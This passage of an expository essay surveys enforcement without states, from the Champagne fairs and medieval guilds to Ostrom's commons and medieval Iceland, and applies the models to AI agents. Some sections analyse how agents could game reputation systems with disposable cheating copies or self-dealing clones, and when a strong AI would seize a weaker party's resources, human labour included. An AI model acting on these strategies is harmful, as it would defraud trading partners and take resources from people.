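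The penalty is also weaker for anyone who does not need the market. If one trader in the example could earn one-half per period by working alone, future trade would be worth only 1.5 more to him than leaving. He would not give up 6 to stay, so he could cheat and ignore the judgment. The judge therefore has little power over an agent that is far more productive than the others and can supply its own needs.

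The judge could be dishonest too. Milgrom and colleagues consider one who threatens to report an honest trader as a cheat unless he pays a bribe. Traders can resist if each expects that paying once will lead to endless further demands. A trader who refuses skips one round of business, and the judge loses his fee. This defence requires more patience than the basic system, and in the example it works only if the discount factor is at least 0.91. At 0.9, a trader would do better to pay a small bribe, cheat his partner and never come back. The model does not solve the harder case of a cheat who shares his profits with the judge in return for hiding his record.

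The judge's records also have to cover the places where traders might go next. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and then return to Champagne in good standing. They acknowledge that their model does not explain how news travelled between trading centres.

### Who enforced contracts at the fairs

In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs' success and decline depended on the policies of public authorities. According to an article on Naked Capitalism (2015), there were no private judges, and a dedicated public court operated throughout each fair. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, mentions doubts in the research about whether the law merchant was a single legal code.

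Milgrom and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that the fairs controlled who came and went and jailed merchants caught cheating, and that the local lord could appoint the judges. Their argument was mainly about merchants who had gone home, where the fair's officers could not reach them. A public court could have used the threat of exclusion against those merchants, so the model may still describe part of how the fairs worked. But the fairs are poor evidence that traders can run such a system without government backing.

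### Disposable names

Both systems work only if cheats keep the same name. A Maghribi trader's name was hard to change because it was tied to his family and birthplace. When Abun was under suspicion, he reminded his reader that he was a Maghribi by adding "al-Qabisi" to his signature, after the North African city where he was born. On the internet, a cheat can get a new name in seconds.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled how the freedom to change names affects cooperation. Players in their model meet at random, can see the full record attached to a partner's current name, and eventually leave the game. When two players meet, each gets 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 2 and the other loses 1. With permanent names, players can trust newcomers and punish only those who have cheated. This fails when players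 can change names freely, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer.

One solution is to make newcomers accept being cheated as their dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, he cheats and the newcomer plays honestly, so the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1. An established player who cheats another established player gains 1 now, but if he then takes a new name, he loses 2 when he next meets an established player. If he is likely enough to remain in the game, he does better to stay honest and keep his old name. The arrangement is wasteful because an established player and a newcomer get 1 between them instead of the 2 they would get if both were honest.

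Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which players distrust newcomers. If everyone stopped cooperating after any cheating, players could trust newcomers, but a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation. So players must distrust newcomers even if nearly all of them are honest.

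Entry fees could replace the dues, but they would keep out players who have little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose an issuer that gives each person just one name for each community. The name need not reveal who the person is, but anyone who ruins its reputation cannot get another.

AI agents could change their names just as easily, so the argument for distrusting newcomers applies to them too. In Friedman and Resnick's model, however, all trades are the same size. An agent in a real market could earn trust in small deals and then cheat in a huge one. To prevent that, the dues would have to match the most an agent could steal under a trusted name. A rich agent might be able to afford dues that a poor one could not.

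An agent could also copy itself, give each copy its own name, and have the copies trade with one another to build up good records. Friedman and Resnick's model rules this out because its traders meet at random. Or the agent could make a copy, have it cheat once, and then shut it down. That copy would have no future trade to lose, and its maker would lose nothing unless others could trace the copy back to it.

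If agents could recognise copies of a cheat, they would have good reason to shun them all, because a copy will probably cheat in the same circumstances, whereas a human cheat's neighbour may well be honest. An issuer of permanent names would therefore have to decide what counts as one agent. If every copy got a new name, an agent could get a fresh start whenever it could pay to run another copy. If all copies shared a name, each would have a reason to stop the others from cheating, but agents would still shun a copy that had since been retrained to be honest.

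## Weak merchants facing strong rulers and raiders

The Maghribi traders could punish a cheat because none of them was much stronger than the rest. A medieval ruler had soldiers, and a foreign merchant in his port usually had none, yet many rulers left foreign merchants' goods alone. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) attributes this in large part to merchant guilds, associations that supervised the merchants of a town or region and could tell them where to trade.

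In their model, a ruler taxes trade and pays for the merchants' protection. He can save money by leaving some merchants unprotected, or he can take their goods. They can respond only by staying away. Greif restates the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, adding that merchants could rarely use force against a distant port because stone fortifications favoured the defender.

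### Why one merchant's boycott fails

A merchant can threaten never to come back, which would deprive the ruler of the merchant's future taxes. This threat works when a port has few merchants, but it weakens as trade grows. Total trade at each port is greatest at some number of merchants, which Greif and his co-authors call the efficient volume. At that point, the last merchant to arrive adds almost nothing to the total, so the ruler loses almost nothing if that merchant leaves.

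As an invented example, suppose x merchants bring trade worth f(x) = 200x − x² a year, which peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The ruler collects 10% of this trade in tax and spends 5% on protection, so at the peak he keeps 500 a year. His discount factor is 0.9, which makes a yearly income starting next year worth nine times its annual amount. If he stops protecting one merchant, he saves 5. The merchant leaves for good, and trade falls to 9,999. The ruler loses 0.05 a year, or 0.45 in present value, which is less than the 5 he saves, so he cheats.

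In general, cheating a small fraction ε of the merchants saves the ruler εcf(x) and costs him about

ε × δ/(1 − δ) × (τ − c) × x × f′(x)

in future revenue, where τ is the tax rate, c is the cost of protection per unit of trade and f′(x) is what one more merchant adds. At the efficient volume f′(x) is zero, so the cost is zero however patient the ruler is.

Having the victim's friends leave too helps only a little. In the example, the ruler would lose 4.05 if three merchants left, which is still less than the 5 he saves, so it would take four to deter him. But if 10,000 merchants shared the same trade, 34 would have to leave whenever he cheated one. In the model each merchant is vanishingly small, so no fixed number of friends per victim is enough.

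If all the merchants leave, the ruler loses 500 a year, worth 4,500, and he can save at most 500 by cheating every one of them. The condition for a full embargo to deter him is

c ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (τ − c),

which in the example is 0.05 ≤ 0.45. What counts now is his average profit from a merchant, which is still large at the efficient volume.

By the same arithmetic, the threat of an embargo can't protect goods worth more than 45% of a year's trade if the ruler could seize them all at once, because he would gain more than a permanent embargo would cost him. Merchants are therefore safer if they keep little within his reach at any one time.

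Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, object that the failure of a boycott by the victim alone depends on how the model treats costs. If the ruler saves only the extra cost of protecting one more merchant, that saving also shrinks to nothing at the efficient volume of trade, and the victim's boycott works as well as a guild's. They add that the victim's boycott fails again if the ruler gains by seizing goods, which is the case that matters most here.

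### Holding an embargo together

Merchants are tempted to break an embargo because, when most of them stay away, the ruler values each one who comes and has good reason to treat him well. In the example, as many as 94 merchants could return and rely on the ruler's self-interest. Such a leaky embargo would not deter him from cheating four merchants, because it would cost him only 1.8 a year, worth about 16 in total, and cheating them would save him 20.

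Greif and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for all merchants to stay away during an embargo because they expect the ruler to rob anyone who comes. They find this implausible, because a ruler desperate for trade would welcome the few who came. They conclude that a guild had to be able to punish its own members.

Some guilds enforced embargoes harshly. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, German towns banned food exports to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers. Norway suffered a famine and made amends. Anyone who broke an embargo on the Russian city of Novgorod faced death. More often, according to *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, the penalty was commercial. Guilds usually had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and an expelled merchant lost his share of the profits.

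Von der Fehr and Harbord think that guilds could have sustained boycotts without coercing merchants. In the historical cases, merchants boycotted a city only after it had refused to compensate them. If merchants demand compensation before returning, each has his own reasons to stay away until the city pays, and the guild need only spread the news and control its membership. The patrols in the Danish Straits suggest that the German towns did not trust their merchants to stay away voluntarily.

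Even a well-enforced embargo could fail to protect merchants. In 1340, the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Genoa enforced the ban strictly. When a sick merchant went home through Tabriz, his father had to explain the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise. In 1344 the ruler promised compensation and good treatment. The Genoese returned, and attackers robbed them and killed many. When a later ruler invited the Italians back, they stayed away.

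### The embargoes of Bruges

In 1252, German merchants won trading privileges in Bruges, Flanders, and ran an office there called a Kontor. They came from many small towns, and the Kontor had no power over a merchant who had gone home. In 1280, after repeated abuses, the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants in Bruges moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. Bruges agreed to new terms two years later. It respected the rights of the other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but ignored its agreement with the Germans.

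The German towns then became better at acting together. When Bremen refused to join the embargo on Norway, the others excluded its merchants from every Kontor. In 1307 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without other foreigners. The city conceded by 1309 and kept the new agreements. Flemish trade grew for the next fifty years.

Another dispute began around 1350, when Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. By then the towns were organised as the Hansa, a league whose general assembly took control of the Kontor in 1356. Two years later the league declared an embargo and threatened to expel permanently any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to split the league by offering privileges to Cologne, one of its members, but Cologne refused. According to museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the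 Trade Boycott of Flanders*, grain became scarce in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all of the Hansa's demands.

The embargo was far from complete. Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, report that merchants from inside and outside the league smuggled goods, and say that the Flemish rulers later rewarded Kampen and Nuremberg, the chief embargo-breakers. They accept that the embargo still hurt Flanders. Bruges is the best evidence for the guild theory because the city treated the Germans badly while they were disunited and better once they could act together. However, it is only one city, and much else changed in those eighty years.

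### Security or monopoly

Ogilvie argues in *The Economics of Guilds* that guilds existed mainly to enrich their members. Rulers gave guilds exclusive rights to trade in return for a share of the extra profits. Merchants outside guilds easily obtained guarantees of safety, she writes, and the most successful trading centres, including Bruges, offered protection to everyone. After the Hansa won exclusive rights over the Skåne fairs in 1370, fewer English and Dutch merchants came and the fairs shrank. When the Norwegian crown began to cut the Hansa's privileges in Bergen after 1440, Dutch merchants arrived and trade grew. Guilds could also endanger other merchants. In 1162, a thousand members of the Pisan guild in Constantinople attacked their three hundred Genoese rivals.

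Dessí and Ogilvie add that most merchant guilds traded only locally and had no foreign ruler to restrain. Guilds that traded in the same port were competitors and seldom supported each other's boycotts. When the Pisans embargoed Sicily in 1137 because its ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Some merchants also had armed protectors. After the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa's fleet attacked him.

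Greif replies that if guilds were only cartels, it is hard to see why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants form them, or why trade grew afterwards. Genoa's trade with North Africa more than doubled after an agreement in 1161 that promised security but reduced customs duties only slightly. But Greif also says the agreement held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies, which weakens the example. Dessí and Ogilvie argue that rulers helped guilds because guilds paid for their privileges with lump sums, loans and military help.

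The two accounts overlap more than this dispute suggests. In Greif's theory, monopoly profits at home keep merchants loyal during an embargo, and he accepts that the Hansa crushed its competitors once its members were safe. Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that a guild able to restrict trade could use that power both to restrain a city and to bargain for lower taxes. A weak group that controls its members and goods well enough to restrain a ruler can also shut out other weak parties, so an embargo is poor protection for anyone outside the group.

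### Villages that sold to armed caravans

A boycott works only if the weak can stay out of reach. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies a case in which the strong travelled to where the weak lived. In the later nineteenth century, caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, carried cloth, alcohol, tobacco and guns into the interior of west-central Africa and brought out ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The middlemen controlled the supply of firearms, could choose weak villages to attack and could escape with what they took, so they could rob villagers who refused to trade.

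The villagers could still decide how much to keep in store. Leeson models the choice as a game in which they first build up large or small stocks, and a caravan then stays at home, trades or plunders. These invented payoffs fit his conditions, with the villagers' payoff first and the caravan's second:

| Villagers' stocks | Caravan stays at home | Caravan trades | Caravan plunders |
|---|---|---|---|
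| Large | 6, 5 | 8, 8 | −6, 12 |
| Small | 3, 5 | 4, 1 | −3, 3 |

The caravan plunders the villagers' stocks if they are large, and the journey isn't worth making if they are small. The villagers therefore keep little and end up with 3, although trade would give both sides 8.

Credit solves this problem. The caravan hands over its goods now, and the villagers promise ivory or rubber that they have yet to collect, so they have little to steal in the meantime. Trade is then worth 8 to the villagers, the same as if they had kept large stocks, and 8δ to the caravan, which must wait for payment. The caravan prefers this to staying at home if its discount factor δ is above 5/8.

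The villagers deliver because the caravan will otherwise come back and plunder what little they have. The caravan's superior force makes its loan safe. In Leeson's payoffs, however, the villagers save no work by defaulting, so even a small threat makes them deliver. If collecting ivory is hard work, the threat must outweigh the effort they would save.

A creditor also has a reason to keep its debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them. As an example of traders protecting their interests, Leeson cites the missionary Frederick Arnot's report that chiefs and traders from Bihe had three caravans plundered after a business dispute. This is evidence that traders took revenge on one another, but it doesn't directly show that they defended indebted villages.

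The evidence for credit itself is stronger. Leeson uses reports by about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. One traveller, Henrique Dias de Carvalho, wrote that nobody could trade in the region with any success without giving credit. The explorer Paul Pogge described traders who paid in advance for tusks, rubber and wax and then waited months or years for delivery. Villagers generally took payment in goods they would soon use up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so a caravan could not easily take its payment back.

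Some villagers also bargained well. The explorer Verney Lovett Cameron complained that people who already had plenty of cloth either refused to sell to him or asked more than he could pay. But debt could be dangerous. David Livingstone recorded that one trader seized ten men and ten goats when a chief failed to repay him.

Credit gave villagers little protection from caravans that wanted slaves, because the caravans could seize the villagers even when their goods were left uncollected in the forest. References to middlemen giving credit are rare in the first half of the nineteenth century and common in the second, after Portugal banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and caravans turned to ivory, rubber and wax. Leeson takes this timing as support for his theory. The timing fits, but credit might also have spread for ordinary commercial reasons, and travellers were better placed to record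 villages that still traded than villages that raiders had destroyed.

Villages whose wealth was in slaves and livestock could not keep their stocks low. Suppose that plundering such a village is worth 6 to a caravan. Only caravans with a discount factor above 0.75 then do better by trading on credit, and less patient ones attack. Many villages charged visiting traders a tribute, which the middleman António da Silva Porto said was necessary "to open the door". A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values trade at 7.2, so it would pay up to 1.2 for permission to trade. In effect, the patient caravans compensated the villagers for some of what the impatient ones stole. Tribute was often an ox, which could be eaten at once, or a novelty such as a watch, which a later raider would not be looking for.

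### When the strong can find a substitute

The German merchants and the African villagers both depended on supplying something that the strong could not easily seize, make or replace. Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a guild had more bargaining power when its goods had no close substitutes. At the efficient volume of trade, a single merchant is unsafe because the ruler loses little without his business. A merchant who breaks an embargo weakens the group because the ruler can trade with him instead of its members.

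Suppose that a strong agent buys a component from a weaker one and gains 10 per period from the trade. It could instead seize the supplier's stocks and energy, worth 60 to it, but the components would then stop because only the supplier knows how to make them. If v is the gain from trade in each period, s is the gain from the best substitute and G is what the strong agent could seize, it leaves the supplier alone when

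δ/(1 − δ) × (v − s) ≥ G.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no substitute, the left side is 90 and the supplier is safe. If a substitute worth 4 per period appears, the left side falls to 54 and the strong agent seizes the 60. A substitute much worse than the original can still end the protection, as long as it is worth more than about 3.3 per period.

The strong agent may attack before the substitute exists. If it knows that it would miss ten deliveries before it could make an equally good component itself, it would lose only about 59 in trade by seizing the stocks now, so it attacks at once. If it would miss eleven, it would lose about 62, so it waits. Human labour could protect people from AI systems in this way only while those systems expected to go on needing it.

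The supplier can stay safe for longer by keeping less within reach, as the villagers did. If it leaves only 20 exposed, it is safe until the substitute is worth about 7.8 per period. But it cannot hide the land it stands on or the power it uses. If the strong agent wants those and has a perfect substitute for the component, it has no remaining reason in this model not to take them.

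## Village commons governed by their users

A pasture, forest or irrigation canal that many people use is hard to divide among separate owners, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. Economists call this a common-pool resource. AI agents that drew on one power grid, or cooled their machines with water from one river, would share one too.

Each user has a reason to take too much. Suppose ten herders share a meadow, and an extra cow earns its owner 5 but eats grass worth 1 to each of the ten. The owner gains 4 and the group as a whole loses 5. If every herder adds a cow, each earns 5, loses 10 and ends up 5 worse off.

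Political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects cases in which users kept a shared resource productive, some of them for centuries, without splitting it into private plots or putting a government in charge, two common remedies for overuse. In the Swiss village of Törbel, residents founded an association in 1483 to regulate their high pastures, forests and waste land. Under a rule of 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who exceeded his quota and kept half the money. Buying land in the village gave outsiders no right to the commons.

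The villagers of Törbel were familiar with private property, since they owned their gardens, grain fields and vineyards privately. Robert Netting, who studied the village, argued that common ownership suits land that has low, unreliable yields per hectare and must be used over a wide area.

### Taking turns at a canal in Valencia

Rain is scarce around Valencia, in eastern Spain, and eight main canals carry water from the River Turia to about 16,000 hectares of mostly tiny farms. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve formal regulations. The regulations set out who could draw water, how to share it in bad years, who would maintain the canals and what fines rule-breakers would pay.

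When water is low, as it usually is, farmers take turns, generally from the head of a canal to its tail. When the water reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes as much as he needs, provided he doesn't waste any. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops in most need and limit each farmer's time.

A farmer whose crop is dying is strongly tempted to steal water, so someone has to keep watch. But keeping watch has a free-rider problem of its own. Suppose one of the ten herders spends 2 on keeping watch and prevents one extra cow. The group is 3 better off, but he saves only 1 worth of grass for himself, so he is 1 worse off.

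Ostrom found several reasons why watching could be worth the effort. In Valencia, the next farmer in line waits by the canal for his water and can easily see whether the man before him overruns his turn. Watchers could also earn money. In nearby Castellón, which had a similar system, the accuser received a third of the fine and the canal's chief officer the rest. In the herders' example, any reward above 1 would make watching worthwhile.

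Watching also shows farmers whether others are keeping the rules. Many will keep a rule only while most others do, because nobody wants to be the only one complying. In the repeated-game models described earlier, players often learn without effort what everyone else did. On a canal, a farmer has to go and look. Even if he catches nobody, he learns that the others are complying and that he can safely do the same.

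The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, called a syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal. He appoints guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canal. The farmers pay and watch the ditch-riders, and a syndic who distributes water unfairly can lose his post.

On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the cathedral. A presiding officer questions the parties in front of a crowd, without lawyers, and the syndics decide the case immediately. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision. The others apply that canal's rules on fines and damages.

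Castellón's books of fines survive for 1443, when there were 441 fines, and 1486, when there were 499. About 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that 1,000 or so irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, so the recorded rate of theft was 200 in 25,000, or 0.8%. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times that rate would be only 3.2%.

The fines were a few pennies at most and probably depended in part on what the offender could afford. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appear in the book only once. Ostrom thinks a small fine can be enough for someone who usually keeps the rules. It reminds him of the rules and shows him that others who cheat are likely to be caught, whereas a harsh fine in a desperate moment would make him resentful.

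Repeat offenders need stronger penalties. Ostrom's best evidence comes from Margaret McKean's study of three Japanese villages, whose written codes set heavier penalties for people with a record of offences. In an ordinary case, a guard might demand cash or saké. Villages could also confiscate the illegal harvest and hold the offender's tools and horse until he paid. In the most serious cases, they could ostracize him and, as a last resort, banish him.

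The Japanese villagers also sometimes punished violations lightly or not at all. In one village, a guard found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the permitted date. They thought the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables, and their fine was a donation to the village school. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in another village stole from the commons. Witnesses kept quiet, and the thieves took only what they desperately needed. Under a grim-trigger strategy, cooperation would have collapsed. The commons survived because people expected the hard times to pass and thought the thefts did little lasting harm.

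In a third village, Shiwa, a single farmer who broke a dike during a drought could badly hurt the others, so all the men patrolled together every night. If an AI agent could black out a shared grid by overloading it once, the grid's users would need joint patrols like Shiwa's rather than a small fine.

### Eight principles and a test

The rules differed greatly from place to place, so Ostrom looked for broader features that the lasting systems shared and proposed eight "design principles". She called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. She had chosen the cases because they had lasted, so they could not show by themselves whether failed systems lacked the same features.

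Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, rated how strongly 91 later studies supported the design principles, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73. Nine mainly theoretical studies averaged 2.33, while the 46 that described cases in detail averaged 3.85.

They also coded 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. The table gives the number of successful and failed cases that had each feature, out of those with enough information to tell.

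| Design principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
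| 4. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments accept the users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Organisation in several nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

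The contrast is sharpest for monitors who answer to the users. These figures suggest that whom the monitors work for matters more than whether there are any. But information on accountability was available for few of the failed systems, and researchers who admire a system may be more likely to describe its monitors as accountable.

Cause and effect can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition. The study's explanation was that villagers had hired the guards because the forests were already in trouble.

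The eighth principle, nesting, is a form of polycentric governance. In Valencia each canal has its own rules, officials and budget. The syndics meet to decide when to switch to low-water procedures, but no canal commands another. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation associations called *zanjeras* share a dam. Each runs its own affairs, and their heads form a board that decides when to repair the dam. This arrangement lets farmers settle a quarrel over a ditch among themselves while still acting together on the river. The evidence for this principle is the weakest in the table. If nesting made no difference, chance would produce an association this strong about one time in fifteen.

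### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Villagers both talk to and punish one another, so it is hard to tell which keeps them honest. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, separated the two in experiments. The title refers to Hobbes's line that covenants without the sword are only words. Participants played repeatedly for money and chose how much to put into a shared pool, whose return fell as the total rose. Some groups could talk, others could pay to fine one another, and others could do both.

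People who could neither talk nor fine each other overused the pool. Talk alone raised joint earnings, although promises were not binding and standard game theory predicted no effect. Fines without talk did much less good, because both the fines and the fees for imposing them came out of the group's earnings. Groups did best when they could agree on a plan and also punish those who broke it.

Hobbes was therefore wrong that words alone cannot bind people, at least in computer experiments at a university. But the experimenters had already done part of a sovereign's job. No player could seize the whole pool or refuse to pay a fine, and all the players had equal resources. A later section describes commons experiments that researchers have since run with language models.

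### Farmers at the head of the canal

Ostrom reports that none of her long-lived cases involved users who differed greatly in wealth, skill or knowledge. But irrigation creates one natural inequality, because farmers near the source can take water before it reaches anyone else. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) uses evidence from Nepal to study how upstream and downstream farmers bargain. Upstream farmers shared water while they needed downstream farmers' labour to maintain the system. They shared less where permanent headworks, the structures that divert a river into a canal, had removed that need.

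An invented example shows why. Suppose an upstream and a downstream farmer each do work valued at 20 on a brush dam every year, and the canal then brings water worth 100. If only the upstream farmer works, the canal brings water worth 60, and he keeps it all, which leaves him 40 after subtracting his work. To get the downstream farmer's help, he must give her water worth at least 20 to cover her work, and he will give her at most 40. If they split the gain from working together equally, she gets water worth 30 and he gets 70, so after subtracting their work she has 10 and he has 50.

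Now suppose someone builds a concrete dam that brings the full 100 with no work. The upstream farmer can take everything. Together the two farmers gain 40, but the downstream farmer loses the 10 she had. In practice, his fields could absorb only a limited amount of water, and some would still run down to hers.

This is the problem of the substitute from the previous section, with labour in place of a component.

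The Philippine federation had no such substitute. Its dam was a hundred metres of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroyed every year, sometimes three or four times. Rebuilding it took several hundred people about a week. In 1980, working members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid labour each, and attendance was about 94%. The three associations that supplied 48% of the labour and materials received 55% of the water, and the three that supplied 22% received 20%. In very dry periods, the downstream associations could have the whole flow for several nights in a row, and they posted people upstream to make sure they got it.

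Some *zanjeras* reduced the inequality between upstream and downstream farmers by giving every member one plot near the head of the canal and another near the tail. If the water ran short, they could leave the bottom section dry, and everyone lost the same amount. AI agents could copy this by each holding some capacity at every point where one agent could otherwise cut off the others.

Making a canal easier to maintain can therefore make it harder to share. Tang and Ostrom describe large, technically advanced irrigation projects that usually cost more and delivered less than their planners expected. Downstream farmers' loss of bargaining power may be one reason, though poor planning could produce the same result.

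A commons can survive inequality among its users. A chapter on irrigation in *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) finds that researchers agree only that the relationship is complicated. In the herders' example, someone who owned most of the cows would bear most of the damage from overgrazing, and might pay for a guard to protect the grass out of self-interest. But he would have no similar reason to protect the smaller herders' share of it.

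### A government in the background

Ostrom's seventh principle requires governments to respect the users' right to organise, so most of these villages had a sovereign above them, which may also have helped settle their disputes. The historian Peris Albentosa argues that the growing state, partly by judging disputes, helped keep conflicts over irrigation in the Valencia region bearable. Cox and colleagues mention that farmer-run canals in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements that courts helped to settle more than a century ago.

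Ostrom replies that no outside authority was present enough in her cases to help enforce the rules from day to day. Farmers and their own guards caught the water thieves. The table partly supports her. Governments also accepted the users' right to organise in 13 of the 20 failures, so official tolerance was clearly not enough. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks users need a government to watch them, but it doesn't show whether the users could have stopped an armed neighbour from taking the canal.

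Garrido (2011) argues in *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* that Ostrom relied on works that described the Spanish canals as democratic, or said that the irrigators could change the rules. Most Spanish specialists disagree with those works. Garrido also finds that some of the eight principles were at times missing, although he thinks her theory still helps to explain how the canals worked. Ostrom's own account of Alicante, further south, supports the specialists. A farmer there needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare, so a system can evidently last for centuries while most of its users have little say in it.

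Alicante also shows what happened when a much stronger party wanted the resource. Farmers there built a large dam in the 1590s that doubled their usable water. The Crown took it over in 1739 and kept it for a century, and the farmers could not choose their own officials for another 25 years. Ostrom observes that a ruler can seize a large structure like this and use it for revenue and power. The Philippine dam would have been far less useful to a ruler, since it was worth little without the hundreds of people who kept rebuilding it.

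## Medieval Iceland: law without a police force

Unlike the villagers of Törbel and the farmers of Valencia, Icelanders had no government above them from about 930, when settlers founded a national assembly, until 1262–64, when they submitted to the king of Norway. Historians call this period the Icelandic commonwealth. It had laws, courts and a great many lawsuits, but no king, army or police. Hall (2018) finds no executive power, little or no taxation and no trace of towns. Icelanders could still act together, as when they adopted Christianity in 999 or 1000.

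Iceland's assembly, the Althing, met for two weeks each summer and had no budget. A council of chieftains made the laws there, and panels of farmers judged cases. The Law Speaker recited a third of the laws from memory each year.

Every farmer with his own household had to follow one of a few dozen chieftains, but he could choose which one and later switch. A chieftain could sell, lend or share his office. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Medieval Icelandic Government*, a chieftain's authority was not territorial and depended on how many followers he had and whether he supported them in disputes. Neighbours could follow different chieftains, and a chieftain who let his followers down could lose them to a rival.

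### Suing a stronger man

Icelandic law treated even a killing as a wrong against particular people. The victim brought the case, or his relatives did if he was dead. They summoned the defendant, found witnesses and gathered supporters to ride with them to court. Many disputes ended in arbitration, and the usual remedy was compensation paid by the wrongdoer to the victim's side.

No officer collected the money. If a defendant refused to pay, or had done something serious enough, the court could make him an outlaw. A full outlaw lost his property and all legal protection. Anyone could kill him without owing compensation, and anyone who sheltered him broke the law. The winning side was responsible for carrying out the sentence.

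Outlawry made it easier to attack a wrongdoer and harder to defend him. The economist David Friedman argued in 1979 that an outlaw who resisted would also add to his opponents, because everyone he injured while defending himself had a new claim against him.

A poor farmer might still be too weak to sue. Friedman answered that victims could give or sell their claims to someone stronger. Suppose a richer neighbour owes a farmer 100. Suing would cost the farmer 10, and he has only a 5% chance of collecting, so he can expect to lose 5. A chieftain with many followers would have to spend 20 but has a 90% chance of collecting, so the claim is worth 70 to him. Any price between 0 and 70 leaves both of them better off.

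If several chieftains want the claim, the farmer can hold out for nearly 70. If only one does, the farmer may get almost nothing. Either way, the neighbour faces a 90% chance of having to pay 100, so the sale can deter him even when it earns the farmer little.

But selling the claim works only if some buyer is strong enough to enforce it against the wrongdoer. If the neighbour is a chieftain, a rival might have to spend 60 for an even chance of collecting 100, an expected loss of 10. The rival would not take the claim even as a gift unless he also wanted the prestige of winning. Friedman accepted that where power was concentrated enough, the strongest men could ignore judgments.

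*Hrafnkel's Saga*, probably written in the thirteenth century, tells of a case like this. The chieftain Hrafnkel kills a shepherd for riding a horse he has dedicated to the god Frey. The shepherd's father is poor, so he hands the case to his nephew Sam, who knows the law. At the Althing, Sam can find no chieftain to help him until two brothers from the far side of the country agree. Their men keep Hrafnkel away from the court, which outlaws him. Hrafnkel goes home and ignores the verdict, so Sam and the brothers capture him at dawn and take his farm and his chieftaincy, but spare his life. Some years later, Hrafnkel gathers a new following, kills Sam's brother and takes everything back. Sam asks the brothers for help again, but they refuse because he lives too far away.

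Much of the story may be invented, but the author evidently expected his audience to recognise how the law worked. A poor man could win against a chieftain if he found strong allies, but his victory lasted only as long as they were willing to come back and help him.

Geloso and Leeson (2020), in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, compare height, wages and population growth, and conclude that living standards in medieval Iceland were apparently no lower than in Europe's states. The data are thin, and equal living standards would not prove that property was equally safe. Friedman estimated that even in the final decades of civil war, the rate of killing in Iceland was about the same as the US murder rate in the 1970s. But the main sources for those decades are sagas about chieftains, which may have left out many humbler victims. Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State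 Socio-Political Order*, criticises how modern anarchists have used the Icelandic example.

### Why anyone would help to punish

Sam needed help from men whom Hrafnkel had never harmed. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) models when such people will help. The model has one seller and two buyers, such as two Icelandic farmers who buy grain from the same merchant every summer.

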